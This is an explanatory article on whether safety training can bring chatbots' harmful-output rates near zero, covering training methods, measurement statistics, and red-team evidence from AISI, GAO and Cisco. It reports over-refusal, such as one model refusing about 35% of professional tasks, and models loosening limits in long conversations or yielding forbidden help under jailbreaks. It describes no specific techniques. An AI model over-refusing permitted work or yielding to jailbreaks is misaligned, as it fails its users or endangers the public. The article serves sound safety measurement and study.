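# Can safety training bring a chatbot's harmful outputs close to zero?

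## What does safety training do, and what is being counted?

In safety training, a developer teaches a chatbot to decline or redirect harmful requests. This comes after pretraining, the much longer stage in which a language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. All the large developers do some version of safety training, but their chatbots still sometimes produce content the developers forbid.

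OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 with a few protections, such as refusing to explain how to hotwire a car. The company warned of "some false negatives and positives for now". Users got around the protections in less than a day, according to a blog post from the following week, which the AI Incident Database lists as *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022). That December, the essayist Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that more training might bring such failures close to zero without ever reaching it.

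People have argued ever since over two claims, that developers can make refusal near-perfect and that completely eliminating harmful output is unrealistic for chatbots of the current design. Both claims appeared together in 2026, after the US government had Anthropic withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). The programmer Simon Willison quoted a news report on the dispute, in which one option was to make sure Anthropic's models "can't be jailbroken", though perfect resistance "may be impossible".

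The claims are compatible because a chatbot that fails once in a million requests is near-perfect by most standards, but its failure rate is still above zero. Whether that rate is good enough depends on who sent the requests and what the chatbot produced when it failed.

### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model does not look up stored replies. As *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) puts it, the model takes an input and produces a distribution over text completions. It builds that distribution in small steps. The text is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

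p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This is why the same question can get different replies on different days, and why it makes sense to speak of a rate. Suppose that for some forbidden request, refusals have a combined probability of 99.9% and replies that help have 0.1%. Someone who sends the request once will almost certainly get a refusal, but if a thousand people send it, about one of them will get help. Safety training shifts probability from the replies that help to the refusals.

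A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Later work followed the pattern of their procedure at OpenAI. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is supervised learning, which trains a model on examples of the answers it should give. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted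 GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The early gains in safety were modest. With a prompt asking for respectful language, the new model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had mostly picked up the standards of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

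*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that human judgements of harm had made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive. Contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, and after one objectionable question the assistant could keep dodging for the rest of the conversation. So the researchers replaced the human labels for harm with around ten written principles, but kept the human labels for helpfulness. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of one principle, and rewrites it. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer gives that help, and the rewrite advises against it because it invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers trained the model on such rewrites. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, they had a model compare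 pairs of answers against the principles, and used its choices to train the model that supplies the reward.

With both kinds of feedback, the chatbot learns only from examples and scores based on the written rules, not from the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argued that a model must then work out the policy from examples, while answering instantly, with no time to think through borderline cases. OpenAI's alternative starts with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it replies, that has not yet been trained on safety data. The developers give the model a request along with the relevant policy text, and record its reasoning and reply. They then delete the policy text from the record and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. After that, they train it with reinforcement learning, using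 a reward model that has access to the policy.

Other researchers use the same method to pass safety reasoning from a strong model to a weaker one. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the teacher models gave harmful replies to some of the training prompts, though the larger teachers did so less often.

OpenAI's next method changed what the training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, complained that refusal training teaches a model to guess the user's intent from the wording of the request. OpenAI's model o3 had given a full answer to a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, then flatly refused a slightly blunter version that asked for exactly the same information. Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply. A safety score s runs from 0 for a severe breach of the policy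 to 1 for full compliance, a helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an invented example, a detailed, dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A curt refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns 0.2. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might earn 0.6, because the helpfulness score gives credit for that too. A borderline answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 earns 0.5, which is less than the good refusal and more than the curt one. The training therefore discourages severe breaches more strongly than slight ones. This suits a developer who cares about severity, but it is a different goal from reducing the number of breaches, which counts them all equally.

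This approach is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-test report published with that model, has a chapter on "safe completions". *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift in academic work, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

### The model and the product

A chatbot's website includes more than a model. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Safety classifiers, which are separate models, read requests or replies and block those they classify as harmful. Staff and software check past conversations for signs of misuse, and the company can ban accounts. In July 2026, Anthropic listed safety training as one layer of its protections for Fable 5, alongside classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

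So "the rate" can mean the model's or the product's, and the two can be very different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their November 2026 successors. During development, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, for testing.

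In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, describes a test of whether OpenAI's model would help someone evade the safety screening of DNA orders. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused 2.1% of the requests. With the full production safeguards on, it refused 100%, so a user of the product would not have noticed the problem. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests even without the classifiers.

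A system prompt can change the measured rate of harmful outputs. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

The product's rate is closer to what the public is exposed to, while the model's rate measures what safety training itself has achieved. The model's rate is also the relevant one when a user gets past the classifiers or the developer turns them off for a trusted customer.

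### What counts as harmful output

A harmful output is a reply that gives the user something the developer's policy forbids because it could cause harm. These policies differ between companies and change over time.

A developer's measured rate of harmful outputs can fall when the rule for what counts as harmful changes, even if the model's replies stay the same. OpenAI's older policy required the model to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues describe a newer rule that tests whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Under it, the model may answer a question about the methods car thieves find most effective with a broad overview of commonly known ones. A grader would probably have marked that overview as a failure under the old policy, but it is a good answer under the new rule.

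Intent is also hard to judge. A request to exploit a particular software flaw might come from a student, a security tester or a criminal, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that labelling such requests is subjective. Their automatic labeller tended to mark requests as malicious, including some that were arguably dual-use, meaning that they had both legitimate and harmful applications. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

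A reply that isn't a refusal is not necessarily harmful. In SecureBio's test, the early GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. This lowered the direct risk, but SecureBio judged that the help could still transfer to the dangerous case. Graders would score such a reply differently depending on whether they count refusals or dangerous replies.

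Developers also have to count over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request. If they counted only harmful outputs, the problem would be trivial, because an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but, as Bai and colleagues remark, completely useless. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. On cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. For Fable 5, the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that it would rather have allowed, and called this a "safety margin".

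*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long professional work and passed them to an older Claude model. The testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

### Who is asking

Most people who use a chatbot want nothing harmful from it. They are more likely to be annoyed by over-refusal than to get harmful output, which they would see only by accident. Some people ask for something forbidden once, in plain words, and give up when the chatbot declines. A determined user keeps trying different approaches to get the forbidden reply. When Anthropic planned its defences against the misuse of its models for weapons, it expected such users to need dozens of queries over weeks if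 not months.

Developers test for these cases separately. Anthropic's system cards cover single harmful requests, harmless requests that touch sensitive topics, and longer conversations. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra covers "challenging prompts" and jailbreaks in separate chapters. A low rate of harmful outputs on plain requests is weak evidence that the rate will stay low when people deliberately try to elicit them.

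Determined users turn to jailbreaks. A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, because a user who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. Anthropic researchers quoted by VentureBeat said that universal jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards".

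The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts in a test that produce harmful output. If a company reports that its defence blocked 95% of jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 5% on that set of attempts. The rate could be very different for attempts by more skilled or more patient people.

The more general term, harmful-output rate, can be a share of replies, conversations or attempts. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, generated four replies to each and graded every reply separately, so theirs is a rate per reply. A conversation with one harmful reply out of twenty has a rate of 5% if replies are counted and 100% if conversations are counted. Someone who gets a forbidden reply only on the last of two hundred attempts has still obtained it, though their attack success rate is 0.5%.

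## How low is the rate for ordinary users, and what does a low rate amount to?

The simplest test of safety training is to send a forbidden request once, in plain words. When Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model helped with the harm in about one reply in nineteen with no system prompt, and about one in two hundred with claude.ai's system prompt. Anthropic ran both tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the full product should fail less often than either figure suggests.

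Both rates apply only to people who ask for something harmful. Most users never do, so the share of all replies that are harmful must be much smaller. Developers publish very little about this share, so it is hard to say how much smaller.

### Plain requests

Anthropic's prompts cover sixteen areas of its usage policy in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. A reply counts as harmless if it does not facilitate the harm that the user asked for, whether or not it is a flat refusal. Subtracting the published harmless rates from 100% gives these harmful-output rates, as a share of replies:

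| Model | Model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Newer models are not reliably safer by this measure. Tested alone, Fable 5.1 failed about 74% more often than Fable 5, which came out three months earlier. On the website, the two models failed at nearly the same rate, so the page or so of instructions added there made up for whatever safety was lost in training.

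The failures were often mild. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly to catch as many kinds of failure as it can, and many of the replies it marked down discouraged drug use. Harm-reduction charities publish similar advice. In July, the company had noticed a similar pattern in Opus 5, which gave longer and more detailed replies than the company wanted in such contexts.

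The average also covers large differences between subjects. On child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to 0.10% of harmful prompts when tested alone and to 0.02% on claude.ai. On disordered eating, the figures were 4.31% and 0.57%. In a separate test of 300 harmful prompts about elections, such as requests for material to deceive voters, the model alone failed on one and the claude.ai version on none.

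OpenAI's current figures come from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't measure how often ordinary users get harmful replies. Its older standard tests used an automatic grader to check that a reply contained nothing unsafe. Models eventually scored so well on them that the tests could hardly show further progress, so OpenAI introduced harder ones. The "Production Benchmarks" in the GPT-6 Astra system card are conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use that OpenAI's existing models were handling badly. Like Anthropic, OpenAI tests the model without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category.

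A score on such a test is useful for comparing one model with the next, but it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT gives a harmful reply, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way. If the company keeps collecting its models' worst replies and testing on them, the scores could stay the same for years while the product gets steadily safer. Comparing Anthropic's 5.33% with an OpenAI error rate can't rank the two companies either, because the prompts, policies and grading all differ.

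### Users in distress

Some of the most serious failures involve people who are not trying to get anything forbidden. A suicidal person may just want to talk, but the chatbot can still break the developer's policy, for instance by agreeing that things are hopeless or encouraging a delusion.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and about 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, a small change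 in how they are detected can change the estimates a lot.

OpenAI had just updated GPT-5, then its main model, with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. On a set of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automatic grader found that 91% of the new version's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also estimated that the rate of substandard replies in real traffic had fallen by 65% in both areas, but it did not give the rate before or after the update.

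OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so multiplying the 9% of replies that still fell short by the 1.2 million people gives a meaningless number (108,000 people a week). The failure rate in an average conversation about suicide is probably well below 9%, but nobody outside the company can say how far below.

Disagreement among experts limits how precisely anyone can measure this kind of reply. OpenAI had clinicians grade more than 1,800 replies, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. When experts disagree this often, the difference between scores of 98% and 99% mostly reflects whose judgement the automatic grader was trained to match.

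The standard is also open to question. In *GPT 5.5*, the AI blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI's scores for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm record only whether the model violated the policy, while he cared most about whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A reply that gives a helpline number and ends the conversation might pass and still leave a desperate person worse off.

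He also saw no improvement in these scores for GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports significant gains on a newer set of conversations about self-harm and violence, in which the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. A model that judged each message separately could fail this test even if it passed every ordinary one.

### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. It explained that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were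 likely to cause failures.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the weakness has persisted through several generations of models. For each test, the company's policy experts describe an imaginary user's personality, aim and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. Anthropic then reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 alone gave harmless replies to 99.30% of the single prompts but behaved appropriately in only 60% of the conversations. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because one bad reply spoils a whole conversation. If each reply were harmless with probability 0.993, independently of the others, a conversation with k replies would be harmless throughout with probability

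0.993^k

For twenty replies, that is about 87%. It would take about 73 replies to bring the figure down to 60%. So unless the test conversations were very long, something else also lowered the figure. The imaginary users may have been harder to handle than the single prompts, the graders may have been stricter, or the model's replies may actually have become less safe as the conversation went on.

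Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was also a little more willing than the previous model to write in an extremist's voice when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. These lapses were not pervasive, and the model usually still refused to give the most dangerous steps, even when it had said too much about related matters. In the self-harm conversations, its main fault was that it tended to agree that self-harm can bring relief, in replies that otherwise discouraged it and urged the user to get help.

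The claude.ai system prompt raised the share of conversations the model handled appropriately from 60% to 94% on suicide and self-harm, and from 84% to 100% on child safety. It made no clear difference on elections, where the model scored 90% without it and 88% with it. Anthropic now relies on this remedy. When Fable 5 turned out in June to handle conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, the company dealt with most of the problem by rewriting the system prompt. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't get that prompt automatically, though Anthropic encourages them to add similar instructions.

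These tests are small. Anthropic gives the 60% a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, which is about what fifty conversations would produce. Because the imaginary user keeps steering towards harm, the tests also don't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of pressure. They don't show how a model would respond to the two-hundredth message from a lonely person who never pushes.

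### From a rate to a number of replies

A rate of one harmful reply in 100,000 would look excellent in a system card. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by the middle of 2025. If a chatbot gave five billion replies a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean 50,000 harmful replies a day, or about 18 million a year. At one in a million, there would still be 5,000 a day. Getting down to one a day would take a rate of one in five billion.

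The published rates can't go straight into this sum, because they are shares of the replies to harmful requests and not of all replies. The calculation needs another factor:

harmful replies per day = replies per day × share that answer harmful requests × share of those that fail

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. At Fable 5.1's 0.47% failure rate on claude.ai, five billion replies would include about 23,500 harmful ones. At the 5.33% rate for the model alone, they would include about 266,500. The true share of harmful requests could easily be ten times higher or lower, and these counts would change in proportion. Real requests may also differ from the test prompts, in which case these failure rates might not apply.

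A total like this gives every failure the same weight. Most of the 23,500 could be over-detailed replies about safer injecting, which would be little cause for public concern, but a handful that gave real help with a biological weapon would matter far more than all the rest. The same total could also come from 23,500 people who each got one bad reply or from a few hundred people who each got dozens.

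### One person, many attempts

Scale affects the individual user as well. Suppose that each attempt to get a forbidden reply succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 1% for ten attempts, 10% for a hundred, and 63% for a thousand. For any small p, 1/p attempts give about the same 63% chance. If the developer cuts the rate to one in a million, a user needs a million attempts to reach it, which is infeasible by hand but less so with a program that sends requests automatically.

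OpenAI now reports a measure that follows this logic. Some of its jailbreak tests allow the attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model that looks nearly perfect on a single attempt can do badly when n is large.

Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are a thousand ways to phrase a forbidden request, and the model always refuses 999 of them and always answers the other one. The average success rate is 0.001, so the formula gives a 63% chance of success in a thousand attempts. But a user who picks one phrasing at random and sends it a thousand times has only a 0.1% chance, because a phrasing that fails once will fail every time. A user who tries each phrasing once is certain to succeed.

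So the formula overstates the danger from people who repeat themselves. (This is because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, so spreading the same average p unevenly over requests raises the chance that all n attempts fail.) But it can badly understate the danger from people who vary their approach, especially those who learn from each refusal what to try next. Users can also share what works, and once one of them posts a working phrasing online, the next needs only one attempt. On the other hand, the developer may notice the first few hundred failures and ban the account before the user reaches a thousand attempts.

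### How many clean trials are enough?

A developer that wanted to prove a very low rate would need an enormous test. Suppose that a model goes through n trials without one harmful reply. If its true rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs a test so long that a model with rate p would get through it cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

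(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean trials. If one of the trials produces a harmful reply, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

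The rule also applies to the perfect scores in system cards. Fable 5.1 on claude.ai passed all 300 of Anthropic's harmful election prompts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1% on prompts of that kind. A test of 300 prompts cannot distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.001% rate, and that difference is large for a model that receives such prompts thousands of times a day.

A large developer could afford to run three million trials, since a model can answer them automatically, but grading the replies is harder. If the automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people will have to read them all to find out whether any reply was actually harmful. If the grader catches only half of the harmful replies, the developer needs six million trials to reach the same conclusion. The trials also have to be a fair sample of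 what users will send. The developer would learn little about other prompts from a million variations on the same few hundred.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to avoid these enormous tests. A model can behave perfectly in a small trial and still fail after release, when it handles millions of times as many requests. Their method uses a small trial to predict those failures.

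A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. For most queries, this is far too small to estimate by sending the query repeatedly. But if researchers choose a particular harmful reply, they can calculate the chance that a query will produce it by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Even when a test has no visible failures, they can then identify which queries are much more likely than others to produce that reply.

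The next step comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. It works because the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of a few regular patterns, even when the rest of the data does not. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which spreads out the tiny probabilities so that the pattern is easier to see. Among the highest scores, they find that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

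log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative. They fit the line to the highest scores in the small trial and extend it. The most dangerous query among n is roughly the one that only 1 in n exceeds, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast.

If the highest elicitation probability is written as 10 to the power −k, so that k = 6 is one in a million, the straight-line forecast divides k by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, if the worst of 100 queries has k = 6 and the worst of 1,000 has k = 3 (one in a thousand), then the worst of 10,000 should have k = 1.5 (about 3%) and the worst of 100,000 should have k = 0.75 (about 18%). A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful replies,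 but among 100,000 different queries from users, there would probably be one that produced a harmful reply nearly one time in five.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours that included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with what happened in much larger ones, up to a thousand times the size. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, which is the earlier formula with a different p for each query:

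1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An error of a factor of ten can change a developer's decision. If the forecast is 1%, the true rate might be 0.1%, and the developer might release the model, or it might be 10%, and the developer might hold it back. The forecast is still far better than an estimate from the small trial alone, which would be zero because there were no failures to count. It is useful mainly as a warning, because it can identify, before the first failure occurs, a kind of request that deserves more training or a classifier.

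Like any extrapolation, the method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the trial, only in greater numbers. That may be a fair assumption for ordinary users, at least for a while. It fails when people deliberately search for queries that produce harmful outputs, because they may find one that would never have appeared in a random sample of any practical size.

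### The average request and the worst one

An average refusal rate doesn't show how the failures are spread across requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model worked as a coding agent and received 61 malicious requests, such as requests to help make malware, ten times each. It refused 90.3% of the time. If every request had the same 9.7% chance of getting through, someone who sent one ten times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But the model would have almost the same average if it always refused 55 of the requests and never refused the other six. Retrying would then make no difference, because those six would succeed on the first attempt and the rest would always fail.

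A larger test makes the average more precise but doesn't solve this problem. Adding one request that always succeeds to 100,000 that always fail raises the average by a thousandth of a percentage point, which no one would notice in a system card. The average is still a fair guide for an ordinary user, who might never think of that request, but someone looking for it needs to find it only once.

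## What happens when a user is determined?

A team of specialists at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for requests that get past AI systems' safeguards. By December 2025 the team had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, but some took far longer than others. The team needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

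### From ten minutes to seven hours

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about the team's work, Xander Davies explained that the testers look for universal jailbreaks. These must keep producing accurate, harmful help over the many exchanges a real project would need, so a single toxic remark doesn't count. The team works with the developers. When it attacked OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, it reported the weaknesses it found and helped fix them.

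The two times, both for biological misuse, also appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that month. In the first test, the expert found and used a public jailbreak. In the second, the expert had to develop a new one, and AISI thinks a novice would have needed far longer.

Once the testers had a jailbreak, it worked about equally well on either model. Under AISI's jailbreaks, a model gives forbidden information about as accurately as an equally capable model with no safeguards. The newer model took roughly forty times as much expert work to break, but its safeguards did very little after that. AISI adds that a compliant answer is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it.

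Biology is one of the topics that developers defend best. When Davies's team attacked a single model on several topics, they needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A monitoring model built to catch biology requests won't stop requests for help with fraud. Topics with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without getting in the way of legitimate users. Even within one topic, coverage was patchy, and the testers found malicious requests that a model would answer without a jailbreak. Defences also vary between companies. Among the latest models at the time, one company's might take thirty minutes to break and another's five hours. The UK AI Security Institute attributes this mostly to how much work each company does on its defences and which products it uses them in.

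Requests for help with physical violence are probably among the harder ones to block, because planning an attack draws on ordinary knowledge about places, tools and timetables. In the Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), analysts who had tried a jailbreak on three popular chatbots judged with moderate confidence that models were unlikely to become much safer while staying fully useful for legitimate purposes. AISI's results suggest that this judgment is too pessimistic, at least for biology.

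### Do more capable models resist better?

Davies recalls that people once expected jailbreaks to gradually disappear as models got smarter, because a smart enough model would understand what the user was trying to do. AISI has data on this from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). The researchers compared the success rate of attacks on each model with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

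A straight-line fit between the models' GPQA scores and their robustness gave an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, where 1 would mean that all the points lay exactly on a line. More capable models tended to resist a little better, but Davies contrasts this slight trend with the fortyfold change in biology, which came from companies deliberately building classifiers and training their models against attacks.

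The competition covered many kinds of request to agents, so the figure might be different for biology questions in an ordinary chat. If the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on defences, that spending explains some of the small correlation, and the figure overstates how much capability helps. AISI also says capability could hurt when a model can understand things that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

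A developer therefore can't count on its next model being harder to break just because it is smarter. The gains so far have taken work, and they have mostly been limited to the topics companies worked on.

### The US government's covert test

AISI's testers are experts. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tried something closer to what an ordinary person might do. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to look into malicious uses of AI, and it released the results in November.

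GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used chatbots that April. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than twelve hours. In every case, the chatbot refused or removed information or the company suspended the account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO did not publish the techniques or reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

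*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the investigation in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. When prompts prepared from published research failed on all four chatbots, they improvised. They planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours, but they succeeded with each one in under 12. They began on free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits.

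If the investigators had stopped after the prepared prompts, all four chatbots would have passed.

To check the plans, GAO's staff visited locations, looked for the materials and consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They did not build or attack anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. As Brinsa points out, GAO defined "viable" narrowly. It meant that someone could probably put a plan based on the information into action, though the attack itself might still fail.

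ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO tested each chatbot only once. Suppose investigators like these had the same probability p of succeeding with each of the four chatbots. The chance of four successes in four tests would be p⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 0.47, so the result is compatible with any success rate from about 47% to 100%. Even a 47% success rate would be a poor record for safeguards against mass-casualty attacks, but with one test per chatbot, we can't rank the companies or tell how a chatbot would have done in the other scenario.

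### What the companies replied

According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies accepted that people can get dangerous information out of their products but disputed parts of GAO's report. They objected that GAO had no control group, so it could not tell whether the investigators would have found the same material with a search engine. They also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company considers lower-risk and moderates differently.

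SpaceXAI's point is not very reassuring, since an attacker can buy a subscription too. The lack of a control group matters more. GAO acknowledges on the web page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information was not new, and stresses that the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. But GAO did not measure how long the same investigators would have needed without a chatbot, so the test can't measure the uplift (how much the model's help adds to what a person could already do with other tools).

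The UK AI Security Institute measured how much frontier models help non-experts write a workable laboratory protocol for a task in virology. Participants using the models had 4.7 times the odds of success of those using only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34% in the other group. Models might help much less with a bombing, or more, and it would take a similar experiment to find out.

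According to Brinsa, OpenAI also said in its response that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is a harmful-output rate of 0.9% per reply, in a test that still produced a viable attack plan. Either those three replies supplied the crucial parts, or much of the plan came from replies that OpenAI's policy allows, each acceptable when read alone. In the second case, OpenAI could reduce that rate to zero and the investigators would still get much of their plan.

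Enforcement came too late to affect the test. One company suspended the investigators' account after the test was over, and two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

### Cisco and the question of grading

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Cisco, a networking equipment maker that also sells security products, had tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Attack success rates across the 15 models ranged from 8% to 88%. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, concluded that no model can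 be completely protected from a persistent enough user.

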